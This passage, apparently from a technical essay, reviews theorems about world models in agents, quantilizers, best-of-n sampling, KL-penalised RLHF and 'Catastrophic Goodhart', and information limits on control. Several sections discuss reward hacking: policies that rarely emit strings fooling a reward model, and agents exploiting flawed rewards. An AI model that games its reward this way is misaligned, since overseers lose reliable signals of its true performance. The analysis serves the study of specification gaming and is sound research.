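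The proof barely uses the assumption that the regulator succeeds at its task. The observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the agent whenever the set of pairs is closed, and the good set is needed only to show that what the agent believes possible is also good. If every pair counts as good, every agent is a good regulator, because the set of all pairs is closed. The agent then believes that anything is possible. The proof doesn't use a notion of agency either. Apart from a technical choice about how to write down the two systems, the definition would also work if the room were regulating the thermostat.

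### The internal model principle

Control engineering has a more demanding result, the *internal model principle*, which *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces to work in the 1970s. A controller can completely remove the lasting errors that disturbances cause, despite changes in the machine it controls, only if it uses feedback and contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. Suppose a car with cruise control reaches a long, steady slope. If the extra throttle is proportional to the shortfall in speed, the car stays slightly too slow, because no shortfall would mean no extra throttle. An integrator, which adds up the shortfall over time, can keep supplying throttle after the shortfall has gone, so its constant output matches the constant slope.

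*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version for any finite set of states. It assumes that the combined system ends up, from any starting point, in a set of states where the error is zero. It also assumes that, while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, and that the state of the outside world can be recovered from the sequence of controller states. Each outside state must then have its own controller state, because if two shared one, the controller would go through the same sequence after both and they could not be told apart.

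The first of these assumptions resembles Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because every starting point leads to a target set. But the argument about shared states doesn't use it, and the forum post *The Internal Model Principle* explains a version in which the system is already in the target set and stays there. Its sequel, *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, points out that this version contains no notion of optimization. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy it, although neither affects the other. The proof relies on success together with the restrictions on feedback and observation. When a commenter on the first post suggested that the theorem assumes its conclusion, the author largely agreed, but said that the theorem's proponents also claim that real controllers meet the assumptions.

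### Measuring how much a regulator achieves

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, includes the amount of regulation in the theorem. He treats the world and the regulator as programs and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The gap Δ measures regulation as the output's complexity with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. *M* is the number of bits we save by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately, and Ruffini says the regulator contains a model if *M* is positive.

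If shorter programs are more probable beforehand, then the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). This follows because a pair becomes less probable as its joint description gets longer, and a world must be roughly as complex as the output it produces on its own. A large gap therefore implies a complex world, which makes the pair improbable unless the regulator shares information with the world.

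Ruffini infers that when the gap is large, regulators that share little information with their world are exponentially unlikely. This doesn't follow, because the bound applies to one pair of world and regulator at a time. Suppose a radio plays *N* bits of random static and the regulator presses the mute button. The gap is about *N* bits, although the button contains no information about the static. Each pattern of static has a probability of about 2^−*N*, as the bound requires, but there are 2^*N* patterns, so their combined probability doesn't shrink as *N* grows. A large gap therefore doesn't show that the regulator has a model. The theorem still can't be stated without the gap, which compares the result with a baseline much as Yudkowsky's measure does.

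*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) rules out the mute button by specifying a task. A system faces one of two equally likely challenges and has to give the matching response. Information about the challenge can reach the response only through a sensor memory and then an action, and a response that ignores the challenge succeeds at most half the time. If the system errs with probability ε, less than one half, each link must carry at least 1 − *h*(ε) bits, where *h*(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. A system that errs 10 per cent of the time needs at least 0.53 bits at each link, and a perfect one needs a full bit. The proof assumes some success at the task, but not perfect success, and it applies equally to an electrical relay that passes on a signal.

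## What do theorems about capable agents' world models assume?

A system that does one job perfectly may not need a model of what it controls, as the putter on the sloping green shows. More recent theorems assume good but not necessarily perfect performance on many tasks. They support a stronger conclusion, that anyone who can query such a system's choices can work out how its environment responds to actions.

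Wentworth called for results of this kind in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem, in his sense, describes the kind of agent that evolution, machine learning or market competition would favour across a broad class of environments. He focused on an agent's "type signature", a term borrowed from programming, which covers what sort of thing its goals and world model are, what inputs they take and how they fit together. For example, a utility function over momentary states has a different type signature from one over whole histories. Wentworth hoped to use such theorems to describe human values precisely enough for AI systems to learn them, and to help researchers recognize an agent with goals of its own inside a trained network.

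He counted the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as early examples, but acknowledged that the coherence theorems don't explicitly include selection. The reader has to add the assumption that dominated strategies will lose out.

### One utility function in many environments

The 2024 theorem of Richens and Everitt, which recovers a causal model from an agent's choices, keeps the utility function fixed and varies the environment. Levine gives the exact hypotheses:

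- The environment consists of variables, each with its own mechanism, which sets its value from the values of its causes.
- An experimenter can replace a variable's value with some function of it, such as a constant, and can hide variables from the agent. The agent knows which change is in force.
- The agent's decision affects its score, but not the other variables that affect the score.
- The observer knows the utility function, and the agent's regret is at most δ under every such change.

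For almost all environments of this type, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. "Almost all" excludes coincidences such as exact ties.

The proof uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose the warehouse door jams on 80 per cent of nights, so the robot should take the dock, worth 2 points, rather than try for shelf A, worth 5 if the door opens. The owner now props the door open on a random fraction α of nights and tells the robot what α is. The door opens with probability α + 0.2(1 − α), and the robot should switch to shelf A when this probability reaches 2/5, or 0.4, which happens at α = 0.25. An observer who knows the scores but not how often the door jams can work this out from the switch. If the robot switches at α = 0.25,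 and *q* is the chance that the door opens when left alone, then 0.25 + 0.75*q* = 0.4, so *q* is 0.2.

If the robot's regret can be up to 0.1 points, it may switch anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275. The observer's estimate of the chance of a jam then lies between about 77 and 83 per cent.

The full proof repeats this for one mechanism after another and recovers which variables influence which, as well as the probabilities. It assumes the observer can query the policy exactly and without limit. Levine lists the number of sampled actions needed as an open problem.

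### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards and with at least two actions, where the agent sees the state and can reach every state from every other.

The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A simple goal names a set of states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

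A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues call it *bounded* if, for every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best attainable chance. They call δ the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves some goal half the time, a bounded agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

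Suppose a push opens a certain door 70 per cent of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this figure from the robot's policy alone. The experimenter lets the robot choose between two tasks. In the first, it flashes a green light, then pushes the door ten times, and the door must open at most *k* times. In the second, it flashes a red light before the ten pushes, and the door must open more than *k* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only commit to the more likely result.

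| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at *k* = 7, the median number of openings. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by ten, giving an estimate of 65 per cent. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might still flash red at *k* = 7, because 38 per cent is more than 0.6 times 62 per cent. But it would have to flash green at *k* = 8, so the estimate would be at most 75 per cent.

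More pushes make the estimate finer. If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the theorem says that the error is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each push uses two subgoals and the light uses one, so ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21. When *p* is one half, the error for an optimal agent at depth 101 is at most 7 percentage points. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 22 points at that depth and 2.2 points at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails therefore determines an accurate model if the bound on its failure rate holds for long enough goals. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* plus a term of order 1/*n*.

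The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the robot can return to the door as often as the goal requires. It therefore doesn't cover environments with irreversible events, such as the robot falling down a stairwell.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals based on 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. Raising the number of attempts to 600 reduced the error for the least experienced agents only to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was recovering their own inaccurate beliefs. These agents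 planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model, not whether agents built without one acquire it.

Doing well at many goals requires less knowledge than doing well under many interventions. Suppose a heater and a fan always change within the same time step. The probabilities of what happens next can be the same whether the heater drives the fan or the fan drives the heater. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is true, as long as nobody disconnects either device.

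### Agents that randomize or can't see everything

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic policy and a fully visible environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For policies that randomize, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green lights always succeeds half the time. That is at least half as good as any other policy, yet the robot's choices reveal nothing about the door. A deterministic robot must choose one light, so its choices are informative for any δ below 1.

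Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original test goals offer a choice among many sequences, because seven openings in ten pushes, for example, can come in 120 orders. In the simpler version, the robot chooses between two sequences, such as *r* openings in a row or *s* failures in a row. Suppose it prefers two openings to ten failures, but prefers ten failures to three openings. If it is optimal, then *p*² is at least (1 − *p*)¹⁰ and *p*³ is at most (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so *p* lies between about 24.5 and 30.2 per cent. The sequences still have to be long, and Cifuentes proves this result only for deterministic policies. The error is of order (log *n*)/*n*, where *n* is proportional to the depth.

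The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. To choose the right light, it has to know how likely the door is to open, but it doesn't have to recognize the door.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the performance condition. Regret has to be small only on average over the test goals, and the policy may randomize. In Nayebi's notation, *n* is the number of attempts rather than the depth. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

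*t*/√*n* + (average regret)/*c* + a term of order 1/*n*,

where *t* = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)] and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The number γ, which lies between 0 and one half, is for the analyst to choose. It separates lopsided bets, where mistakes are costly, from close ones. If one light wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, always choosing the wrong one gives a regret of two-thirds. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, the regret is only 4 per cent, so a low regret says little about which light the robot chose.

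With γ = 0.25, *t* is 1.73 and *c* is 0.667. The table uses an average regret of 0.05 and ignores the term of order 1/*n*.

| Attempts | *t*/√*n* | Regret term | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.075 | Above 1, so empty |
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

The regret term does not depend on the number of attempts. A γ closer to one half makes the term smaller, but never smaller than the average regret, because *c* is always below 1.

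A better proof couldn't remove this floor. Suppose at least one in 20 transitions is impossible. An agent might treat exactly one in 20 of all transitions as certain when they are impossible, and answer perfectly about the rest. Its average regret is 0.05. Its average error is also about 0.05, because its estimates for those transitions are off by 1. Richens and colleagues' assumption excludes this agent because the agent fails completely at some goals.

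A robot with one attempt only needs to know whether the door is more likely to open than not. It can choose perfectly without knowing whether the chance is 51 per cent or 99 per cent. We learn even less from goals that must be achieved at the next step. An optimal agent takes the action most likely to succeed, so its choices only show how the actions compare. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices put no limits on any individual probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of *p*.

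Nayebi also considers hidden states, but uses bets on what the agent will observe. Perfect bets at even odds don't determine the probabilities, because an agent would bet the same way on an event with a 60 per cent chance as on one with a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. We used the same kind of comparison to find the robot's utility for the dock, but here the unknown is a probability. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

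Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose a closed door always looks the same to the robot, but opens 25 per cent of the time after a frost and 75 per cent of the time after a thaw. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is at least one-third. A robot with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes frost from thaw. Wentworth's revision of the good regulator theorem has a similar conclusion, but it assumes perfect play and the smallest possible memory, neither of which Nayebi's theorem requires.

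### Is the performance bound a definition of goal-directedness?

The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't seem to depend on a notion of agency, although it uses a definition of an agent. That definition, which they call minimalist, has only two parts: a policy that takes a goal as an input, and a bound on how badly the policy performs over a list of goals. The goals come from outside, so the agent doesn't have to want anything, and it must be ready to switch from any goal to its opposite when the experimenter asks. Richens and colleagues say that the definition assumes only competence, and that they don't aim to define goal-directed behaviour completely.

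Satisfying the bound is still a much stronger condition than maximizing some utility function, because the goals are fixed beforehand. The twitching robot maximizes some utility function but fails almost all of these goals.

Cifuentes's proof suggests a system that meets the bound on every test goal but that few people would call goal-directed. Imagine a machine that stores one number for each transition. When it receives a test goal, it compares *k* with the relevant number, flashes the appropriate light and then moves at random forever. Because the test goals have no deadline, random movement will eventually bring the machine to the door and make it push often enough. If the stored numbers are correct, the machine is optimal on every goal that the proof uses, even though it never plans a route or corrects its course.

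If the machine counts as goal-directed because it achieves its goals as reliably as anything can, then "goal-directed" is just another name for the performance bound. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed also counted, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

The proofs need the bound, as the coin-tossing robot shows. They also need a suitable family of goals. If we leave out every goal that involves pushing the door, an agent can be perfect at the remaining test goals and know nothing about the door. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer to observations instead of true states, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know any of the transition probabilities.

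Shrinking the family to a single goal still leaves some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much, for a deterministic policy that is optimal for any one non-constant reward function on states. Before seeing the policy, the observer treats all environments with *n* states and *m* actions as equally likely. Learning the optimal policy then provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

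The proof uses a symmetry between policies: for any two, we can exchange the effects of the actions on which they differ. This turns each environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where the other is, without changing the volume of environments. Each of the *m*^*n* policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are too rare to matter. Learning which policy is optimal thus narrows the possible environments by a factor of *m*^*n*.

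With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, the same number needed to write the policy down. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits fall far short of a full model. The result also holds for a policy that collects as little reward as possible, because that policy is optimal when the sign of every reward is flipped. A policy that always takes the same action, whatever the environment, provides no information about it.

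Harwood and colleagues consider a single reward function a more natural goal than the sequences in the 2025 theorem. Nayebi groups their paper with *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) as work that recovers models when the environment is fully visible. Khetarpal and colleagues also study partial models, in their case because language models are limited as full models of the world.

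The conclusion about a full model therefore depends on the system being competent across a family of goals that covers the transitions in question. It holds whatever the reason for that competence, and whether or not the system has a goal when nobody gives it one.

### Having a model and using it

The title of the 2025 paper says that agents "contain" world models, while the theorem shows that the policy determines a model. These claims are nearly the same if a world model is information from which the environment's responses can be predicted. For example, the answers that the machine with the cards gives about one transition are a series of reds followed by a series of greens, so a single number can record them all. The cards are therefore a table of transition probabilities in slightly different notation.

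But the machine uses the cards only to choose its first light. It has no mechanism for planning a route from the numbers, though a person could use them that way. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Levine gives similar warnings, as do Harwood and colleagues.

The theorem can't show that a system lacks a model either. An agent may have an accurate model but plan so badly that it violates the performance bound. In that case, researchers might learn more about the model by examining the agent's internal activity than by observing its choices.

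Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem about an agent's own beliefs. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its model of the world, whether or not that model is accurate. The procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the real probabilities. This version assumes more about the agent than the performance bound does, because it presupposes that the agent has a model.

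Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a door has two handles, and a hidden coin toss decides whether each one works. In one version, both handles work on heads and neither works on tails. In the other, the left handle works on heads and the right one on tails. Each handle opens the door half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the left handle has just opened the door, the right one would also have opened it in the first version and would have failed in the second. Nayebi uses a case of this kind to prove that competence at the test goals doesn't generally determine such counterfactuals.

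### Training does not appear in the proofs

These proofs start from a finished policy and a bound on its regret. They don't model training, evolution or competition, so they apply equally to a policy that was trained, written by a programmer or found by chance. When Nayebi writes that a family of tasks "selects for" a structure, the underlying result is that policies without the structure have higher regret. The title *Selection Theorems* therefore fits what Wentworth wanted to explain better than it fits what these proofs establish. To apply the theorems to a trained system, we must also assume that training produces low regret on a suitable family of goals.

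Richens and colleagues suggest how that could happen. An agent may need a model to do well at a variety of training tasks, and it could then use the model on tasks it has never seen. But few training programmes would ask a robot to make a door open at most seven times in ten, and Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also work, and their experiments use a simpler set than the main proof does. They also propose trying the extraction procedure on existing agents that can follow new goals written in linear temporal logic without further training.

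## Which bounds depend on a measured amount of optimization?

Some results include a measure of how strongly a system optimizes, usually in bits, in the bound itself. The theorems on world models limit regret and do not need such a measure. Most of the results that include one concern choosing options by a flawed score. The highest-scoring option can do harm that an ordinary option would not, and these bounds limit how much the expected harm grows as the choice becomes more selective.

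The number in the bound might measure optimization, or only the distance between two probability distributions. If it measures only distance, the bound holds whatever made the distributions differ, including an accident.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as *q* shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

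Let D(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and Q(*a*) the quantilizer's. Dropping everything outside the top fraction *q* and rescaling the rest multiplies the remaining probabilities by at most 1/*q*, so Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now take any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*).

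The expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base cost, even if nobody knows the cost function. If the base cost is 0.001, the limit is 0.01 when *q* = 0.1 and 1.024 when *q* = 1/1,024. If the cost is the probability of a disaster, a limit of 0.01 is useful, but a limit of 1.024 rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

For these two quantilizers, log₂(1/*q*) is 3.3 and 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the limit. This quantity resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power. If optimization power is measured against the base distribution and there are no ties, every action in the top fraction *q* has at least log₂(1/*q*) bits of it.

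The cost bound depends on the largest value of the *density ratio* Q(*a*)/D(*a*), which is the system's probability of choosing an action divided by the action's probability under the base distribution. The proof never uses the ranking of actions. The same bound therefore holds for a system that lists the actions alphabetically and samples from the first tenth of the distribution, although alphabetical order optimizes nothing. A low score in bits also doesn't guarantee a low cost. Suppose the base distribution makes a million plans equally likely, and a system always picks the 100,000th best. That plan scores only 3.3 bits, but its probability rises from one in a million to 1. If it carries all the cost, the expected cost rises from 0.001 to 1,000.

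Taylor's other main theorem does need the ranking. It concerns the strategy with the highest expected utility among those whose expected cost stays within 1/*q* times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. Under this limit, no action *a* can have a probability above D(*a*)/*q*, because a cost that falls on that action alone would exceed the limit. The best strategy gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this allows and the others none, which is what a quantilizer does. The alphabetical clerk meets the same cost limit but gains no utility. The utility function is an input to this theorem, and the conclusion is about maximizing it.

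Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where the hidden part of the designer's goal can be good as well as bad. If the possible harms are limited but the benefits are not, the quantilizer's guarantee is weaker than what imitation or maximization can offer. If neither is limited, the quantilizer has no guarantee. For example, suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 might draw only from the harmful half.

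MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, mentions this weakness and adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They do badly because the density ratios of successive choices multiply. Suppose a system makes 20 choices, each time taking the better of two equally likely options. Each choice has *q* = 1/2, but the whole sequence has a base probability of only 1 in 1,048,576. If the cost falls on one sequence, such as a code typed one digit at a time, the expected cost can rise about a millionfold. If the costs of separate choices add up, the expected total at most doubles.

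Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. One task rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task. In a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These systems only approximated quantilizers because they had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations.

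### The best of several samples

A simpler way to get better answers from a language model is to draw *n* of them, score each with a reward model and return the best. An answer can be returned only if it was drawn at least once, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its chance on a single draw. The density ratio is therefore at most *n*, and the expected cost is at most *n* times the base cost. With *n* = 16, which is 4 bits on the logarithmic scale, a base cost of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.016.

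Researchers more often report the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) between the new distribution P and the base distribution D:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(*a*) log [P(*a*)/D(*a*)].

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, weighted by the new probabilities. For the best of *n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* if there are many possible answers and no ties. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

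To derive it, let *u* be the fraction of base answers that score below a given answer. The density ratio at that answer is *nu*^(*n*−1), which reaches *n* when *u* = 1. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so the average logarithm of the ratio is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 16, this is log 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, but not always its exact value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence stays below 1 bit however many samples we draw.

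Both measures are Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. The KL divergence has order 1, and higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence for the best of 16 samples at 3.05 bits for order 2 and 3.64 bits for order 10. As the order grows, the bound approaches log *n*, which is 4 bits for *n* = 16.

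The next table compares these distances with Yudkowsky's measure for a million equally likely answers with no ties. The last column gives the average optimization power of the answers each rule returns.

| Rule | Largest density ratio, in bits | KL divergence, in bits | Average optimization power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Best of 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| Worst of 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 0.09 |
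| Random from the top sixteenth | 4 | 4 | 5.44 |
| Random from the bottom sixteenth | 4 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Always the 62,500th best | 19.9 | 19.9 | 4 |

Returning the worst of 16 answers moves the distribution exactly as far as returning the best, so neither distance shows whether the selection favoured good answers. Optimization power does show this, but it doesn't limit the cost. The rule in the last row has less optimization power than returning the best of 16, yet its expected cost can be up to a million times the base cost, compared with up to 16 times for the best of 16.

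The argument for the limit of *n* applies however the rule chooses among the samples, even if the rule returns the longest answer or a saboteur wrote it to return the most harmful one.

### Large rewards at a small divergence

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train the language model to give answers that get a higher reward. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the original model.

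*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail. The proxy reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error. If *U* has a *heavy tail* under the original model, then for any target reward and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. A heavy tail means that the probability of *U* exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows.

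The construction uses a high threshold *t* and raises the chance that the reward exceeds it to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*, while keeping the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold the same. This adds roughly *c* or more to the average reward, because rewards above the threshold are at least *t*. The table uses *c* = 10 and an error that originally exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³.

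| Threshold *t* | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | Density ratio above it | KL divergence, in bits | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1.52 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.22 | about 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹³ | 0.0004 | about 15 |

The policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error in its favour. With a large enough *c* and a high enough threshold *t*, it can achieve any gain at any divergence. This would not work if the chance of the error exceeding *t* fell like *e*^(−*t*), because raising that chance to 10/*t* would require a divergence of about 10 nats even at very high thresholds.

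If the true utility has a light tail, its average must approach the original model's as the divergence shrinks to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit with no gain in true utility.

In the table, the density ratio grows as the divergence falls, which explains why limiting the ratio controls the expected cost but limiting the divergence doesn't. The expected cost depends on the ratio itself, while the divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so a ratio of 10¹³ barely raises the divergence if it occurs in only one in 100,000 of the new policy's answers.

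For example, suppose an answer with a cost of a million has a base probability of one in a billion, so the base expected cost is 0.001. A rule with a density ratio of at most 16 keeps the expected cost to at most 0.016. A rule with a KL divergence of at most 2.65 bits, the figure for best of 16, can give that answer 10 per cent of the time, which raises the expected cost to 100,000. A limit on the order-2 Rényi divergence does bound the expected cost if we also know a limit on the average squared cost.

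### Does anything in these proofs optimize?

The catastrophic result is about which policies exist. Its proof reweights the original model's answers and doesn't depend on how a policy came about, so it would apply equally to a fault that replaced one answer in 100,000 with a string that fools the reward model. The result also doesn't predict that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence grow. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a set value, where making rare exploits more extreme may increase reward more than improving ordinary answers.

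Their positive theorem does assume an optimizer. If the error *X* and the true utility *V* are independent and both have light tails, and *V* has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to *e*^(*U*/β), where *U* = *V* + *X* and β is the weight of the penalty. Since *e*^(*U*/β) is the product of *e*^(*V*/β) and *e*^(*X*/β), and *V* and *X* are independent, the policy favours high true utility just as it would without the error.

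We can't replace the optimal policy here with one that merely earns a high reward. If the error has no upper limit, a policy that uses only the factor *e*^(*X*/β) can also raise the reward indefinitely without changing true utility. This theorem therefore depends on optimality in a way that the catastrophic theorem does not.

The proof also needs a stricter tail condition than the paper's, which counts an exponential tail as light. If the probability that the error exceeds *x* falls like *e*^(−*x*), no optimal policy exists once β drops to 1, because the penalized reward then has no upper bound. The proof works if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's do.

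Kwa and colleagues also study selection without a divergence penalty, where only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold are kept. This is the same as quantilizing, with *q* equal to the original model's chance of exceeding the threshold. If the errors are independent of the true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the selected answers returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises. As *q* shrinks, a quantilizer can therefore lose all its benefit while the limit on the harm it can cause keeps growing.

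It also matters whether the error is independent of the true utility. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero unless the true utility lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, yet extreme selection does not produce extreme utility. They give the limit of the expected true utility as 0. It is actually 1, because among the answers with large errors, selection favours those with slightly higher utility, but this does not change their conclusion.

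To find out which case applies in practice, they looked at the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for strings with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that used the best such string 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats (about 19 bits) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

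Yet Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true performance falls when training optimizes a reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these models are not independent of the true utility. If so, neither the light tails nor the divergence penalty explains why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained system always departs somewhat from what its developers intended, because nobody can specify human preferences exactly and training never fully achieves its stated objective. Since nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization starts to do harm, they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI.

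A limit on optimization could be set in KL divergence or in density ratio. A cap on KL divergence doesn't bound the expected cost if rare costs can be large enough. A cap on the density ratio bounds the expected cost only at a multiple of the base system's, so it helps only if the base system is already safe. A system trained to do things that the base system almost never does would also exceed any modest cap. Regulators would face a further difficulty with either unit, because both measure the shift in behaviour rather than the effort that produced it.

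### Information and control

A different kind of bound, from physics, limits how much a controller can achieve with what it observes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) measures control by how much it reduces a system's entropy, the same quantity that the regulator minimizes in the good regulator theorem. The paper compares *open-loop* control, which ignores the system's state, with *closed-loop* control, which responds to it.

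Let *X* be the system's starting state and *C* the controller's action. The *mutual information* I(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The theorem is

closed-loop reduction ≤ largest open-loop reduction + I(*X*; *C*).

One bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* has three steps:

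1. Once we fix the action, a closed-loop controller does the same thing as an open-loop one, but to a narrower range of starting states. It can't lower the entropy of that range by more than the largest open-loop reduction.
2. Averaging over actions, the final entropy given the action is at least the starting entropy given the action, minus that reduction.
3. The final entropy without knowledge of the action is at least as large. Since the starting entropy exceeds the starting entropy given the action by exactly I(*X*; *C*), the bound follows.

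Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without seeing the switch, the controller can't reduce the switch's entropy. If it sees the switch, it can make sure the switch always ends up in the up position, which removes 1 bit. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it receives 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, which is the most it can remove with that much information.

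The bound also gives a minimum for how much information a controller needs. In a chaotic system, every available action may increase the uncertainty by at least some number of bits per step. The controller must then gather at least that many bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

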